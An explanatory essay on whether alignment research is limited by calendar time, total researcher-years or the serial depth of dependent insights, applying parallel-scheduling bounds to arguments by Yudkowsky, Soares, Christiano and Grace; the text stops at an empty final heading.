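# Calendar time, researcher-years and serial depth as measures of alignment effort

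## The three measures and how they limit one another

Alignment research tries to make advanced AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, and to verify that they do. People who argue about AI policy often estimate that solving this problem will take another ten, thirty or a hundred years of work. They care about the number because companies keep building more capable systems, and a solution that comes after the first dangerous system comes too late. But "years of work" can mean elapsed time, the total labour of everyone in the field, or the length of the longest chain of discoveries that each depend on the previous one. Hiring a thousand people adds labour but may not speed up discoveries that have to be made in order.

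Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and was among the first to work on the problem, gave a number of this kind in his 2023 TIME article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*. He wrote that AI had taken more than 60 years to reach its capabilities at that time, and that making superhuman intelligence safe "could very reasonably take at least half that long", which would be 30 years or more.

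If it refers to elapsed time, an estimate of thirty years made in 2023 is a forecast for 2053. The figure already includes the effects of whatever hiring, funding and luck the forecaster expects before then.

If thirty years of alignment work is a measure of labour, the amount depends on the number of researchers, which is unstated. Suppose the field has 300 researchers, a round number chosen only for the arithmetic. Thirty years of their work is 9,000 researcher-years, which would take 600 people fifteen years or 900 people ten.

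The remaining possibility is that the slowest sequence of discoveries, each dependent on the one before, takes thirty years. In that case, 6,000 people would take as long as 600. The field could finish sooner only if the sequence required fewer discoveries or researchers made each one faster.

Yudkowsky's comparison with the history of AI also implies different amounts of effort depending on the measure. His 60 years are calendar years, and most of the labour fell late in them because AI grew from a tiny field to a huge one. If the field had doubled every ten years (again an invented rate), all the labour of those 60 years would equal about 14 years of work at the field's final size. "Half as long as AI took" would then mean either 30 calendar years or about seven years of work by the whole AI field at its final size. Neither figure measures how much of the 60 years went on insights that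 had to wait for other insights.

Yudkowsky had separated the measures ten years before. In *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* (2013), he asked whether slow growth might be good news for "friendly AI", his name then for AI with safe goals. Faster growth produces more geniuses, and some would work on safety, but others would work on unfriendly AI, which he thought "probably parallelizes better and requires less serial depth of research". One can accept this claim about how the work is arranged without having a view on how many years either project takes.

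### Definitions

Calendar time is the time that passes between two dates, however many people work in between. T stands for the calendar time the research takes, and D, for deadline, stands for the calendar time researchers have before someone builds a system they cannot control. If T is larger than D, the research finishes too late.

Researcher-years (W), sometimes called person-years, measure total labour as the number of researchers multiplied by the years each works. Headcount (P) is the number of researchers, human or automated, at work at one time. Ten people working for three years supply thirty researcher-years, and so do thirty people working for one. The two arrangements are interchangeable only if the work is parallelizable, meaning that people can divide it among themselves without waiting for one another.

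Serial depth is the length of the longest chain of insights in which each depends on the one before. Suppose researchers must learn how a model represents a goal before they can build a detector for bad goals, and must have the detector before they can check whether a training method removes such goals. That chain has a depth of three. Two hundred other useful findings that depend on none of these steps would add to the labour without increasing the depth.

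Depth is a count. It has no unit of time in it, and a claim about depth implies no date until someone adds a claim about pace. The duration comes from multiplying:

serial time (S) = serial depth × time per step

Time per step is how long one step takes at a given speed of thought and experiment. Five steps of six years each make a serial time of thirty years. If researchers come to think and experiment twice as fast, the serial time drops to fifteen years, but the depth is still five. If the field instead discovers that it needs a sixth insight, the depth rises to six and the serial time, at the original speed, rises to thirty-six years.

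Multiplying serial depth by the time per step gives the serial time when all steps take equally long. Otherwise, the serial time is the total duration of the slowest chain, which may not be the one with the most steps. For example, if a problem has one chain of ten one-year steps and another of three six-year steps, its serial depth is ten, but its serial time is eighteen years, the duration of the three-step chain.

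Computer scientists met the same pair of quantities when they began to split programs across many processors, and in their usual model the number of steps equals the duration. *Provably-Efficient Online Adaptive Scheduling of Parallel Jobs Based on Simple Greedy Rules*, a chapter on dividing processors among programs, represents a job as a graph in which each vertex is an instruction lasting one unit of time. The "work" is the number of vertices, and the "span" is the number of vertices on the longest chain of dependencies. A span of 40 is therefore both 40 steps and 40 units of time. Research has no step of standard length, so anyone who borrows these terms has to track the number of steps and their duration separately.

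### Two floors and a ceiling

Suppose someone knew W, S and P. How long would the research take?

There are two floors. P people cannot supply more than P researcher-years in a year, so T is at least W/P. And nobody can start a step before the previous one ends, so T is at least S, at any headcount. Lecturers at MIT teach these as the work law and the span law. Together:

T ≥ the larger of W/P and S

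The floors rule out schedules that are too short, but they do not guarantee that any real schedule comes near them. For that one needs a ceiling, and it comes from a condition on how people behave: nobody stands idle while there is a task ready to start. In computing the name for a schedule of this sort is "greedy". Princeton's *Parallel Schedules*, a set of course notes, defines a greedy scheduler as one that starts a task the instant the task is ready and a processor is free. For any greedy schedule,

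T ≤ W/P + S(1 − 1/P)

The argument behind this goes back to Graham's *Bounds for Certain Multiprocessing Anomalies* (1966). Graham considered a fixed set of tasks, each with its own duration, where some tasks must finish before others can start. Identical processors take tasks from a priority list, and each processor finishes one task before starting another.

To see how much time workers spent idle in a finished schedule, we can trace a chain of tasks back from the one that finished last. At the latest moment before that task began when someone was idle, something it depends on must still have been in progress, or the idle worker would have started it. The same reasoning applies to that earlier task, and we can repeat it until there is no earlier idle moment. Each task in the resulting chain depends on the one before it, and whenever anyone was idle, somebody else was working on a task in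 the chain.

The chain lasts at most S, so the periods when anyone is idle add up to at most S. At least one person is busy throughout these periods, so at most P − 1 are idle at once, and total idle time is at most (P − 1) × S. The workers are present for P × T researcher-years, which is the sum of the useful work W and the idle time. So P × T is at most W + (P − 1) × S, and dividing by P gives the ceiling on T.

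In *The Parallel Evaluation of General Arithmetic Expressions* (1974), Brent derived the same formula differently. Brent considers a computation with q operations that would need t steps with unlimited processors, and replays it step by step with only p processors. A step with s operations then takes s/p units of time, rounded up, and the total is at most t + (q − t)/p. With W for q, S for t and P for p, this rearranges to the ceiling above, for tasks that all last one unit.

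A shorter proof gives a slightly looser result. Stony Brook's *CSE613 lecture 4*, which credits the theorem to Graham and Brent together, divides the schedule into steps in which every processor is busy and steps in which at least one is not. Each fully busy step completes P units of work, so there can be at most W/P of them. In any other step, every ready task is running, so the longest remaining chain gets shorter by one, which can happen at most S times. The whole schedule therefore takes at most W/P + S steps.

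A field that keeps its people busy takes no longer than the time the labour would take if it divided perfectly among them, plus roughly the time of the slowest chain of dependent tasks. No schedule can be shorter than either of those times, so this "greedy" schedule takes less than twice as long as the best one. Graham's exact bound is a factor of 2 − 1/P, where P is the number of researchers.

The two floors meet when the headcount P equals W/S, a ratio worth computing before debating whether to hire. Well below that headcount, labour is scarce and doubling the staff nearly halves the time. Well above it, the serial chain takes up almost all of the time, and doubling the staff barely shortens it. Two people who agree on the depth of the problem can therefore still disagree about whether hiring helps, if they have different headcounts in mind.

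### What the result assumes

Graham assumes that all the tasks are listed at the start, and researchers have no such list. This matters less than it might seem, because greedy scheduling requires knowing only which tasks are ready now, and in the computing chapter just mentioned the graph of tasks unfolds while the job runs. The more serious difference is that researchers, unlike processors, can work on the wrong task for years at a time. Dead ends add to W, and when they lie on the slowest chain they add to S as well.

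The workers are also equal, in that any of them can do any task. If only three people in the world can do the next task in the chain, a manager can no longer ensure that nobody is idle while a task is ready, because the idle people cannot do the ready task.

These models leave out the time that coordination takes. Brent states that he ignores the time for accessing data, storing results and communicating between processors. According to the notes from Princeton, no scheduler is perfectly greedy, because assigning a task always takes some time. Coordination takes longer among people. Newcomers need training, and the people best able to train them may be the ones working on the chain, which the training would then delay.

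Even when coordination takes no time, adding workers can make a project take longer. This is the "anomaly" in the title of Graham's paper. With a fixed priority list, an extra processor changes which processors are free at each moment, so a long task that used to start early may start late. Graham gives examples in which the total time rises after adding processors, shortening tasks or removing dependencies. Going from n processors to n′ multiplies the total time by at most 1 + (n − 1)/n′, or 1.45 for a move from ten workers to twenty. Graham also notes that someone free to rewrite the list can always do at least as well with more processors as with fewer, because the anomalies come from the order in which the processors take up the work.

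Most of these departures from the model slow research down. Dead ends, scarce skills and meetings all make T longer than the ceiling allows, and none of them brings T below W/P or S. The two floors are therefore fairly safe to apply to a research field as long as the estimates of W and S hold, while the ceiling describes an unusually well-run field. The floors could fail if those estimates change, for instance because a new idea makes three of the expected steps unnecessary.

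### Soares's toy numbers

The best-known numerical example in the alignment debate comes from Nate Soares, who published it in 2022 while leading MIRI. He supposed that aligning an artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with roughly the range of human abilities) takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 come in five-year chunks that people can work on in parallel. The other 100 come in four chunks of 25 serial years, each of which takes at least 25 years however many people work on it. He used the example to argue that serial work is the bottleneck.

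W is 1,000. The 900 person-years divide into 180 small chunks, which 180 people could finish in five years. Soares thought it more realistic to imagine 1,800 people over ten years, with a tenth of them doing the job correctly half the time. That would yield 900 useful person-years (1,800 × 10 × 0.1 × 0.5) from 18,000 paid ones. W in the formulas is the useful 900 if P counts only effective researchers, and both have to follow the same convention.

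S is less clear, because Soares did not say whether the four long chunks depend on one another.

If the four long chunks can run side by side, S is 25 years. W/S is then 40, and 40 people are enough to finish in that time. Four of them each spend the 25 years on one long chunk, while the other 36 do five small chunks each, which covers all 180. A thousand people would still need 25 years. Only 184 of them would have work on the first day, and only four would after five years. The other 816 would never have any.

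If the four chunks must be done one after another, S is 100 years. The labour is still 1,000 person-years, but only ten people can stay busy throughout, with one on the chain at any time and nine on the rest.

The shortest possible times, in years, are as follows.

| Headcount | Long chunks side by side (S = 25) | Long chunks in sequence (S = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 100 | 100 |
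| 20 | 50 | 100 |
| 40 | 25 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 25 | 100 |

The columns agree for fields of up to ten people, because the amount of labour limits progress whether the problem is deep or shallow. Researchers in such a small field would not notice which kind of problem they had. The columns differ only for larger fields, and at 40 people they differ by a factor of four.

These times assume the best schedule, which keeping everyone busy does not guarantee. In the sequential version, if ten people all start with the 180 small chunks, which may be more pleasant, those take 90 years. One person then starts the chain, which takes another 100 years while the other nine have nothing to do. The work takes 190 years when 100 was possible, even though nobody was ever idle while a task was ready. No schedule that meets that condition can take longer, because the ceiling is 1,000/10 + 100 × 0.9 = 190 years.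 In the side-by-side version with 40 people, starting with the small chunks delays the long ones by 20 years, so the work takes 45 years instead of 25. With 184 people, the order would not matter because every chunk would start on the first day. Extra people can therefore reduce the delay from starting the slow part late, even when they would not shorten the best schedule.

Soares's remark about a deadline makes it fairly clear that he meant the four 25-year chunks to run side by side, which puts S at 25 years rather than 100. He wrote that if AGI is 26 years away, bringing it two years closer is fatal, even if the field gets all 900 years of the parallelizable research done in exchange. This is right if S is 25 years, because a 26-year deadline leaves one year to spare and a 24-year deadline is one year short. Finishing the 900 person-years removes nine tenths of the labour but doesn't reduce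 S, so four people would each still have 25 years of work to do in 24 years. If S were 100 years, the project would already miss the 26-year deadline by 74 years, and two years more or less would make no difference. Soares also refers later to "the 25 years in the toy model" as if that were the whole serial requirement.

Readers at the time had trouble with this. The comments include a request for a definition of "serial time" and a restatement of the model as three stages in strict sequence, each at least five years long, for a minimum of fifteen years. The restatement is coherent but describes a different model, in which each stage takes at least five years because, beyond some number of people, newcomers can only repeat what others are already doing. Such crowding does set a minimum length for a stage, and from outside it looks like dependence between steps. But a new way to divide the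 work can relieve crowding, whereas a chain of dependent steps can be shortened only by removing steps or doing them faster.

Some of the confusion is about words. Soares calls serial time a resource, something that a person who hastens AGI "burns". In that usage it is the time left before the deadline, which is D. In the scheduling formulas S is what the problem requires. The comparison between the two is the point of the example, and it comes with a matching comparison for labour. For the research to be finished in time, both of these have to hold:

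D ≥ S

P × D ≥ W

A group can pass one test and fail the other. A thousand people with 24 years have 24,000 researcher-years for a problem that needs 1,000, but they fail on S because 24 years is too short for the chain. Ten people with 26 years have enough time for the chain, but they fail on W because they have only 260 researcher-years. A group can also pass both tests and still not finish in time, as would happen to the 40 people who began with the small chunks.

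The toy model includes serial time but not serial depth, since Soares gives the length of each long chunk without saying how many insights are in it. Elsewhere in the same post, he imagines that the field may have to rebuild its basic concepts three times, with new researchers each time, before it can see the problem clearly, and he calls 25 years fast for that. Three rounds in 25 years is a depth of three at a little over eight years per step. If each round took half as long, S would fall to twelve and a half years. If the field needed six rounds at the old pace, S would be 50 years. A reader who knew only the original "25 serial years" could not tell whether the number of rounds or the time per round had been wrong.

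### What changes each measure

Hiring raises P, and so the labour available each year, but does not change the chain of serial steps. A delay in the arrival of dangerous systems raises D, which increases both total researcher-years and the number of serial steps that can be completed. With 40 people and eight years per step, two more years add 80 researcher-years and a quarter of a step.

A researcher who works twice as fast supplies two of today's researcher-years in one year, as hiring a second researcher would, but the extra speed also shortens the time spent thinking in each step of the chain. If a step takes eight years, half spent thinking and half waiting for experiments, doubling the speed of thought reduces it to six years, not four. For automated researchers, running more copies is equivalent to hiring, while making each copy faster also shortens the thinking in each step.

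Better tools are the hardest change to classify. A program that automates routine experiments reduces the labour a result needs, and if those experiments are among the steps that must be done in order, it shortens those steps too. Some methods might let people work in parallel on steps that seemed to require a fixed order. *How to parallelize inherently serial theory work*, a discussion thread that takes up Soares's examples of theorists who work alone for years, collects ideas for doing this because nobody has shown it to be impossible. Such a method would reduce the serial depth itself, which none of the other changes can do.

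| Change | Calendar time available (D) | Researcher-years | Serial depth | Time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | No change | More available each year | No change | No change |
| Delay | More | More available in total | No change | No change |
| Faster thinking | No change | More available each year | No change | Shorter, except for experiments |
| Better tools | No change | Fewer needed | Lower, if dependent steps can run side by side or drop out | Shorter, if the tool speeds up work on the chain |

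## The view that the longest chain of insights sets the limit

Yudkowsky and Soares have argued that the main danger for alignment is that time will run out before the slowest chain of insights is finished, and that hiring more researchers cannot prevent this. Yudkowsky made this case in 2013 while discussing whether economic growth was good news, and Soares did so in 2022 while discussing which alignment research was worth doing.

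### Yudkowsky's argument about growth

In *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*, Yudkowsky described the future as a race between friendly and unfriendly AI. He thought friendly AI would most likely lose because of the "total serial research depth" needed for a theory of stable self-improvement, which would explain how an AI could keep rewriting itself without changing its goals. He thought it less likely to lose because nobody would find a way to give the AI the right goals to begin with.

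He expected safety work to be more mathematical and to depend more on insight. People who only wanted a powerful AI could "cobble together lots of pieces", which many people can work on at once. Their approach would probably also gain more from computing power. Economic growth pays for more researchers and computers on both sides, so he expected it to speed up unfriendly AI more than safety work. He preferred worlds where unfriendly AI would arrive by default in 2055 to worlds where it would arrive in 2035.

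Wei Dai, a commenter in the thread under the 2013 post, illustrated this with numbers. Suppose unfriendly AI takes 1,000 units of work and friendly AI takes 2,000, and the world does 10 units a year on the first and one unit a year on the second. With no growth, unfriendly AI arrives after 100 years. If both kinds of work grow by 5% a year, it arrives after about 35. Safety researchers have done 100 units of work by the deadline in both cases, because they always do a tenth as much as the AI field. Growth doesn't reduce their total work, but it removes about 65 of the years in which one insight could follow another.

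Wei Dai used the numbers to make a looser point, that a longer wait leaves more time for something to change in safety's favour. The same numbers can be used to answer another commenter, mwengler, who objected that if everyone's share of the work stays the same, a slower economy only delays the result. That objection holds if labour is all that matters, but not if safety depends on a chain of insights whose steps take a fixed number of years, because a delay then lets researchers complete more steps.

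Yudkowsky expected people to reply that growth also frees money for safety research and might bring forward technology for making people more intelligent. He answered, as he had about the extra geniuses, that growth speeds up AI too. He wanted to know whether a conscientious person should take or avoid opportunities to speed up the economy. He did not propose slowing it down, which he thought risky and unlikely to have much effect.

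### The charge that the argument has too many steps

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied that the argument needed all of the following to be true:

1. The future depends mainly on whether people build friendly or unfriendly AI.
2. This will happen quite soon, and relevant AI work has already begun.
3. The outcome depends mainly on having a theory of how an AI's goals stay stable.
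4. Compared with building unfriendly AI, the main difficulty of that theory is its serial depth.
5. An extra 1% of economic activity this year noticeably changes how parallel the work is.

Christiano did not see how anyone could give any of these five claims more than a one-half chance, and he put all five together at less than 1%. (Five independent claims at one half each would come to about 3%, so he must have thought some of them much less likely.) Even if the whole story were true, he guessed, a year of 1% higher productivity would make the future only 0.002% worse. Multiplying by 1% gives an expected loss of 0.00002%. He thought growth probably did several orders of magnitude more good by reducing the risk of war.

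Yudkowsky answered that almost anything looks improbable if you divide the path to it into enough steps. Before the moon landings, he could have listed many plausible requirements, some of which would have proved unnecessary. He put the odds of the first claim at between 5:1 and 10:1 in favour. He thought the second was irrelevant, since even 80 years would not have convinced him that there was enough time. He merged the third and fourth into one claim, that safety contains insight-heavy problems which are harder to divide than AI work, and gave it between 2:1 and 4:1. He gave the fifth 10:1 or better, because he thought a richer planet would almost certainly have more AI researchers. Multiplying the corresponding probabilities gives between 50% and 66%.

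The gap between 1% and 50% comes partly from the two men estimating different things. Christiano wanted to know how much this effect of growth matters, while Yudkowsky wanted to know whether it is good or bad, however small. An effect can be harmful and still be too small to matter next to the effect on war. Christiano's figure is a much stronger objection to worrying about growth than to the idea that alignment needs a long chain of insights. Only his third and fourth claims address that idea, and Yudkowsky called the merged version of those claims the main weak point in his own case.

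Christiano disputed that point too. He suggested that there may simply be two approaches to AI, one safe and one unsafe, with no special set of theoretical problems to solve first. Or there may be many approaches, and someone has to work out in advance which are safe. He argued that in many such cases having more people at work does no harm, and in some it helps. He compared the problem to building a dam, where it would seem ridiculous to say that adding people makes the builders less likely to understand the dam before they finish it. The comparison suits a field that already has its basic theory, as dam engineering does, but it is weaker for alignment if Yudkowsky is right that the theory does not exist yet and rivals can finish without it.

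Wei Dai questioned whether the theory of self-improvement was necessary. If people could solve the problem of goals in a general enough way, the first friendly AI might design an entirely new successor and pass its values on, and might do this only a few times. The chain of insights would then no longer include the part that Yudkowsky expected to be deepest. The problem of goals would remain, and Wei Dai thought it was the harder of the two because it is more philosophical and the world has less untapped philosophical talent than technical talent.

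Yudkowsky wrote later in the discussion that it had led him to question his conclusion about growth, though not yet to reject it.

### Whether institutions can divide serial work

The commenter owencb agreed that the distinction between serial and parallel work was important, but argued that science already has institutions, such as peer review, that make serial work divisible. According to owencb, such institutions let mathematicians explore new areas quite quickly. On this view, extra labour helps more with a serial problem than Yudkowsky supposed.

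Peer review probably helps by letting other people check a result while its author, or somebody else, starts on the next one. Suppose a chain has three steps of eight years each, including two years of checking per step. If reviewers do all the checking in parallel, the serial time falls from 24 years to about 18. Adding people produces that saving, but even more reviewers cannot reduce the 18 years further, because each insight still depends on the one before it.

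When another participant asked how safety work could be made easier to divide, Yudkowsky imagined a competent government running something like the Manhattan Project, with thousands of researchers and strict secrecy. He thought it "might not cure required serial depth" but would let more people work at once without leaking ideas that others could use to build unfriendly AI. He also thought it politically impossible. His answer suggests that he distinguished serial depth, where steps have to wait for earlier insights, from work that could run in parallel if researchers felt able to share what they knew.

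People may also misjudge the depth of their own field. Vaniver, another commenter in the same thread, suspected that researchers see their own work as more serial than it is and other people's as more parallel. As a test, Vaniver suggested asking whether you would rather have two of you working for six months or one of you working for a year, and whether you would give the same answer for somebody in another field. The people who think alignment is deep are often the ones who work on its concepts. They know their field best, but this bias, if it exists, would affect their estimates.

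The commenter jimrandomh thought that progress in computer chips was more serially limited than safety research, because chip research already had plenty of money and had probably used up the gains from adding people, while safety research had very little money. Yudkowsky replied that safety seemed to him to be mostly about serial depth, and unfriendly AI mostly about the cumulative volume of parallel research. That may be true of each problem as a whole, but it does not answer the point about funding. A field with too few people for its parallel work will go faster if it hires, even if the longest chain of insights will eventually limit its progress.

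### Grace's argument that growth favours serial work

Katja Grace, who also works on the future of AI, replied to Yudkowsky's post less than two weeks later. She accepted his other assumptions but argued that growth has the opposite effect from the one he claimed.

If the economy grows and the population does not, each person gets more done in a lifetime. The number of AI researchers at any moment need not change much, but each does more before retiring and being replaced by a beginner. One person who remembers all of the work can then do what several people would have done in turn. Grace's examples were robotic cars and better coffee lids, which leave researchers more hours for research. She argued that growth therefore lets people do things faster, which is like slowing down time.

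Yudkowsky doubted that Christiano would agree with her, but Paul Crowley, who had talked to both of them the day before, reported that Christiano seemed to find the argument strong. Christiano then joined in to explain why. He said "parallel" can refer to how many people work at the same moment, which growth hardly changes, or to how many people work on the project in total, which growth reduces because each person does a larger share. If both somewhat hurt serial work, growth helps it overall. Yudkowsky would be right about the direction of the effect only if the number of people working at once mattered several times more than the total.

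In the terms used here, Grace argues that growth shortens the time per step, while Yudkowsky argues that it shortens the time before the deadline. Both can happen together. For example, a chain might need 25 years when 26 are available. If growth makes AI development 20% faster, the deadline comes after 21.7 years. If alignment researchers also get through their steps 20% faster, the chain takes 20.8 years and they still finish in time. If they speed up by only 10%, it takes 22.7 years and they finish a year late.

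The disagreement depends on whether growth speeds up thinking as much as it speeds up AI. Grace allowed that Yudkowsky could be right about the effect if growth sped up some activities more than people's ability to think and prepare, but she did not find that obvious and said it would be a separate argument. Yudkowsky had given one plausible reason to expect it, which was that AI gains more from extra computing power, but that reason does not depend on how long the chain of insights is.

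### Soares on conceptual and behavioural work

In 2022, Soares was answering people who do capabilities research, which makes AI systems more powerful, and defend it by saying that it helps alignment even more. His argument does not depend on economic growth.

Soares's rule of thumb was that alignment work is more parallelizable the closer it is to observing how present systems behave. His clearest example of parallelizable work was a kind of psychology for AI. If developers could build minds that people can understand, and had good tools for looking inside them, enough researchers could study one such mind and work out what it was thinking. They would not need to wait for one another's observations. Soares doubted that the field would get this far, but if it did, he could imagine this study taking up most of the human labour that alignment ever needed.

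The other extreme, in his view, was work that needs a theory of minds or optimization, or the right concepts for thinking about them. Until somebody finds the right concept, other researchers may not know what to measure. A lot of alignment research in 2022 seemed to him to lie between these extremes.

Soares supported the claim about concepts with examples from mathematics and physics. He found it hard to imagine getting general relativity, or Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry, without one person withdrawing for several years to rework the ideas. In other cases he thought one lifetime was not enough, because a field often grows up around slightly wrong concepts, and the people who learned them first find them hard to give up. The next generation learns enough of the technical machinery to understand the problem while still young enough to look at it afresh. He saw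 this pattern in analysis (the theory behind calculus), metamathematics and quantum physics.

If that is how alignment will go, the time per step depends partly on how long it takes to train people. A university that teaches a thousand students at once still cannot get any of them from beginner to critic of the field's foundations in six months. More students do improve the odds that one of them will see the problem differently, so headcount still has some effect on how soon a new idea arrives. Soares did not discuss how large that effect might be.

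### His dialogue about the last few years

Soares presented the disagreement as a conversation with an imaginary, unusually conscientious capabilities researcher. The researcher argues that alignment is hard partly because there is no artificial mind to study yet, and that building one would help. The researcher also promises to pause when things get dangerous.

Soares replies that there will probably not be much time left by then. He expects several groups to make the same discoveries at about the same time, and the field to publish most of the critical ideas before it learns to keep them secret. He also points to poor computer security and to excited people who will persuade themselves that it is safe to continue.

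The researcher concedes the point about calendar time but expects many more researcher-years. With a misaligned system in front of them, the researcher argues, the best minds of the day will turn to alignment, other people will take the danger seriously, and solving it will pay well. Soares thinks the world will behave less sensibly, but he grants the prediction for the sake of argument. He says the plan still fails if alignment needs much serial work. He thought 25 years would be quick for three rounds of rebuilding the field's concepts, so five years would hardly be enough, however many people joined.

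The researcher may be right that most of the labour will come in the last few years, but researcher-years would then grow much faster than calendar time or serial depth. If the number of people rises from 300 to 30,000 for the final five years, those years supply 150,000 researcher-years, as many as the original 300 people would supply in five centuries. The chain of insights would still advance only about as far as the original 300 could take it in five years, unless the newcomers or the new systems also make each step faster.

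Soares applied this argument to research that advances both alignment and capabilities, which people sometimes justify by saying that it yields two units of alignment progress for every unit of capabilities progress. He thought that in most such cases they were gaining parallelizable labour but losing calendar time, when "the serial alignment labor is the bottleneck". He was fairly confident that a large share of the people at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta's AI laboratory who defended capabilities work in this way were doing more harm than good.

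He felt much better about some theoretical work in agent foundations, which studies what goals and decisions are in any intelligent system, even though it might also help capabilities. He guessed that it would probably fail but wanted more people to try it, as long as they avoided publishing large advances that would bring AGI closer. He admitted that if such unusual research shortened the time left before AGI, it could do so by a lot. Each mainstream advance was likely to shorten it by less, because somebody else would often have had the same idea within months or a few years.

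### Objections to Soares

One reader noticed that all of Soares's examples came from mathematics or theory, which the reader called almost uniquely serial among human activities. Engineering work is much easier to divide among people working in parallel, as the speed of technical progress in wartime shows. If alignment is more like engineering, then the development of general relativity is a bad guide to how long alignment will take.

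Another participant replied that the choice of examples was no coincidence. The participant argued that alignment was not yet an engineering problem, because researchers had no idea how to align a powerful AI even in principle. Once a chain of insights had produced the framework, a huge number of engineers could build on it in parallel, and most of the labour would come at that stage.

This reply depends on the premise that engineering has to wait for theory, and often it hasn't. People built working steam engines for about a century before anyone had a science of thermodynamics. A third reader made the related point that a practical craft of alignment, without a full theory, might be good enough for systems up to some level of ability, and that people could then use those systems to improve the craft. In that case, Soares's conclusion need not hold. But steam engineers could learn from boilers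 that exploded, while people who share Soares's view think the first serious failure with a powerful AI may leave no chance for another attempt.

Another objection is that the next insight in the chain may depend on experiments with a more capable model. A reader commenting on Soares's post gave an example from interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained model. Small image networks trained on handwritten digits learn filters that people cannot make sense of, while deeper networks trained on photographs learn filters that are mostly understandable. Researchers who refused to look at larger networks might have concluded that such filters have no meaning. Building a more capable model can therefore bring the next insight sooner.

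Whether faster capabilities research helps depends on which dates it moves. Suppose the last ten years of the chain can begin only once a certain model exists. If capabilities research delivers that model four years sooner and dangerous systems two years sooner, researchers gain two years for that last part of the chain. If it brings both forward by four years, they gain no time for that part and lose four years for any work that did not need the model. During the discussion, someone claimed that keeping real systems close to the technical frontier would usefully lengthen the dangerous period, and a participant asked why the end of the period would not move as much as its beginning.

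A reader asked Soares whether he had a similar model for building AGI without aligning it. If building AGI also took a long chain of insights, alignment researchers who helped only with the parallelizable part of capabilities would hardly bring it closer. The reader guessed that Soares expected AGI to need few further serial steps, which fits Yudkowsky's 2013 picture of an AI cobbled together from pieces. If few steps do remain, almost any help with capabilities could use up time that alignment needs.

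Someone else pointed out that putting serial work first takes unusual foresight. The field has to know which work is serial and which line of it is productive, and it may find out only by doing a lot of parallel work. Ten years on the wrong chain are worse than ten years of observations, since the observations might have shown that the chain was wrong. This weakens the case for moving everybody onto the most conceptual problems, but not the case against shortening the deadline, because a field that does not know whether its chain is the right one needs more time.

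One reader wanted numbers, arguing that nearly everything people do has some effect on when AGI arrives and that other effects are often much larger. Soares's toy model cannot settle how these effects compare, because in it losing two years is fatal only when the chain of insights takes almost exactly as long as the time available.

As a rough calculation, suppose someone thinks the chain is equally likely to take anything from 0 to 50 years, and expects the deadline to fall within that range. Losing two years then turns success into failure with a probability of 2 in 50, or 4%, and losing one month does so with a probability of about 1 in 600. A project that shortens the available time by a month is worth it if the alignment labour it supplies raises the chance of success by more than 1 in 600. Soares may be right that most such projects fail this test, but he would need to estimate their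 benefits to show it, and his example includes no such estimates.

### What the argument proves and what it assumes

If the slowest chain of insights takes longer than the time available, the research will be late however many people work on it. Yudkowsky and Soares can prove this part of their view because it follows from the definitions, and nobody in either discussion refuted it. The imaginary researcher's plan is wrong for the same reason, because it offers more labour as a replacement for time.

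Whether the chain is that long is a separate question, on which both men offered judgments supported by examples. Soares's cases show that some important problems in mathematics and physics needed many years of concentrated thought or a new generation of researchers. He picked them because they fit the pattern, so they cannot show how often hard problems follow it or whether alignment does.

Yudkowsky's premise is also weaker than it may seem, because it only compares two fields. Safety research could be harder to divide among researchers than AI research and still need only a short chain of insights. If alignment needed five serial years and AGI needed two, alignment would be the more serial problem, but ten years would be more than enough to solve it. To conclude that failure was likely, he also needed a view about the actual number of years. In 2013 he only hinted at one, when he said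 that 80 years would not reassure him.

For a long time, little had been written to support even the claim that AI safety research is less parallelizable than AI research. In 2020, someone who found the claim intuitive posted *Is AI safety research less parallelizable than AI research?* to ask where they could read an argument for it. One reply quoted Yudkowsky's 2013 post, which spends only a few sentences on the point. Another linked to an interview in which Christiano appears to reject the idea.

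## The view that total researcher-years set the limit

Someone who doubts that alignment needs a long chain of insights can still think it needs an enormous amount of work. If researchers can do that work in almost any order, the field will finish once it has done enough good research, and bringing in additional capable people is the most useful way to help. Christiano is closer to this view than Yudkowsky or Soares, though he does not fully hold it.

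### Christiano on what more research can do

Paul Christiano, then working on alignment at OpenAI, explained his views in a 2018 podcast interview with the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*. The interviewer asked how much the outcome depends on technical research and how much on the behaviour of companies and governments. Christiano ranked the difficulty of the problem as the largest uncertainty, people's behaviour second and research done in advance third, but said that research was much easier to increase. He called 10% more of it "incredibly cheap" and said an equally big change in people's behaviour would be a huge undertaking.

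This argument depends on extra research making some difference. A common objection is that it won't, because alignment is either easy enough that somebody will solve it anyway or so hard that work done now won't help. Christiano thought there was a significant probability that the difficulty lay in between. He added that early work would help people find out how hard the problem is. If it looked very hard, they would have more reason to agree on drastic policies and would want to know as soon as possible.

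The work he described at OpenAI could use many people at once. His team wanted to run experiments while still working out whether the ideas behind them made sense. It was hiring engineers who could learn machine learning within months, and he listed related questions for computer scientists, philosophers and people who study human judgment. Soares, by contrast, thinks the field lacks people who have spent years learning its technical machinery and can still question its foundations.

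Christiano also funded Ought, a non-profit that was studying how to break hard questions into pieces that many people could each answer without understanding the whole. He mainly wanted to use this to supervise AI systems that are smarter than their supervisors. If research questions can be divided in the same way, some of what now looks like one person's long train of thought could be done in parallel. He described the project as a way to get evidence on whether such division works, which nobody yet knew.

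Christiano had some sympathy for a view he considered typical in machine learning, that people will learn to correct misbehaving systems through experience, without "heroic acts of understanding". On that view, alignment requires hardly any insights that build on one another. He did not see how anyone could be very confident of it, but he said his plans would be much the same whether he gave it a probability of 20% or 50%.

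One remark suggests that Christiano did not think only in terms of labour. He guessed that a researcher who is a year ahead now might be 11 months ahead in five years and eight months ahead five years after that, because other people would make the same discoveries. A one-year lead would stay at one year if everyone had to work through a fixed chain of insights at the same pace. If only labour mattered, the lead would shrink as the field grew, because a larger field gets through the same work sooner. In a field that doubles every three years, it would fall to about four months after five years and to little more than one month after ten. Christiano's rough figures fit either a field that grows slowly or one whose progress depends on more than labour.

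Because the lead shrinks, he also thought early research matters most if AI arrives soon. He doubted his current work would be relevant if AI took another 50 years, since other people would have so long to rediscover it.

### A problem of unknown difficulty

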